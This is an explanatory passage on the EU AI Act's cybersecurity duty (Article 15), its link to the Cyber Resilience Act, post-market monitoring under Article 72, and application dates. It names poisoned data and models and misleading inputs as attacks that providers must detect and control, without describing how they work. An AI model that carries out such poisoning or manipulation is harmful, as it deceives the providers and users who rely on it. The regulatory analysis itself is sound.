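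The summary in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* mentions several cybersecurity threats, including poisoned data and models, misleading inputs and breaches of confidentiality. The article's text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks where appropriate. The duty to detect matters because good accuracy alone would not satisfy it, even though Article 15 also requires providers to declare accuracy figures. The article does not specify how a provider should detect an attack or how many it may miss.

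The July regulation adds another way to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Authorities will treat a high-risk system as compliant if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets certain of that Act's conditions. This avoids two assessments of the same product. Whether it leads to good monitoring of prompts and retrieved documents will depend on how assessors apply the Act to AI.

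AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets out the duty that most resembles whole-system monitoring. Throughout a high-risk system's lifetime, its provider must actively collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include cybersecurity, so the provider cannot monitor accuracy alone. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

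The provider must write a monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the general start date for Article 72 as 2 August 2026, which has passed. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect until they do.

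Even then, many systems will remain outside these duties, because a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.
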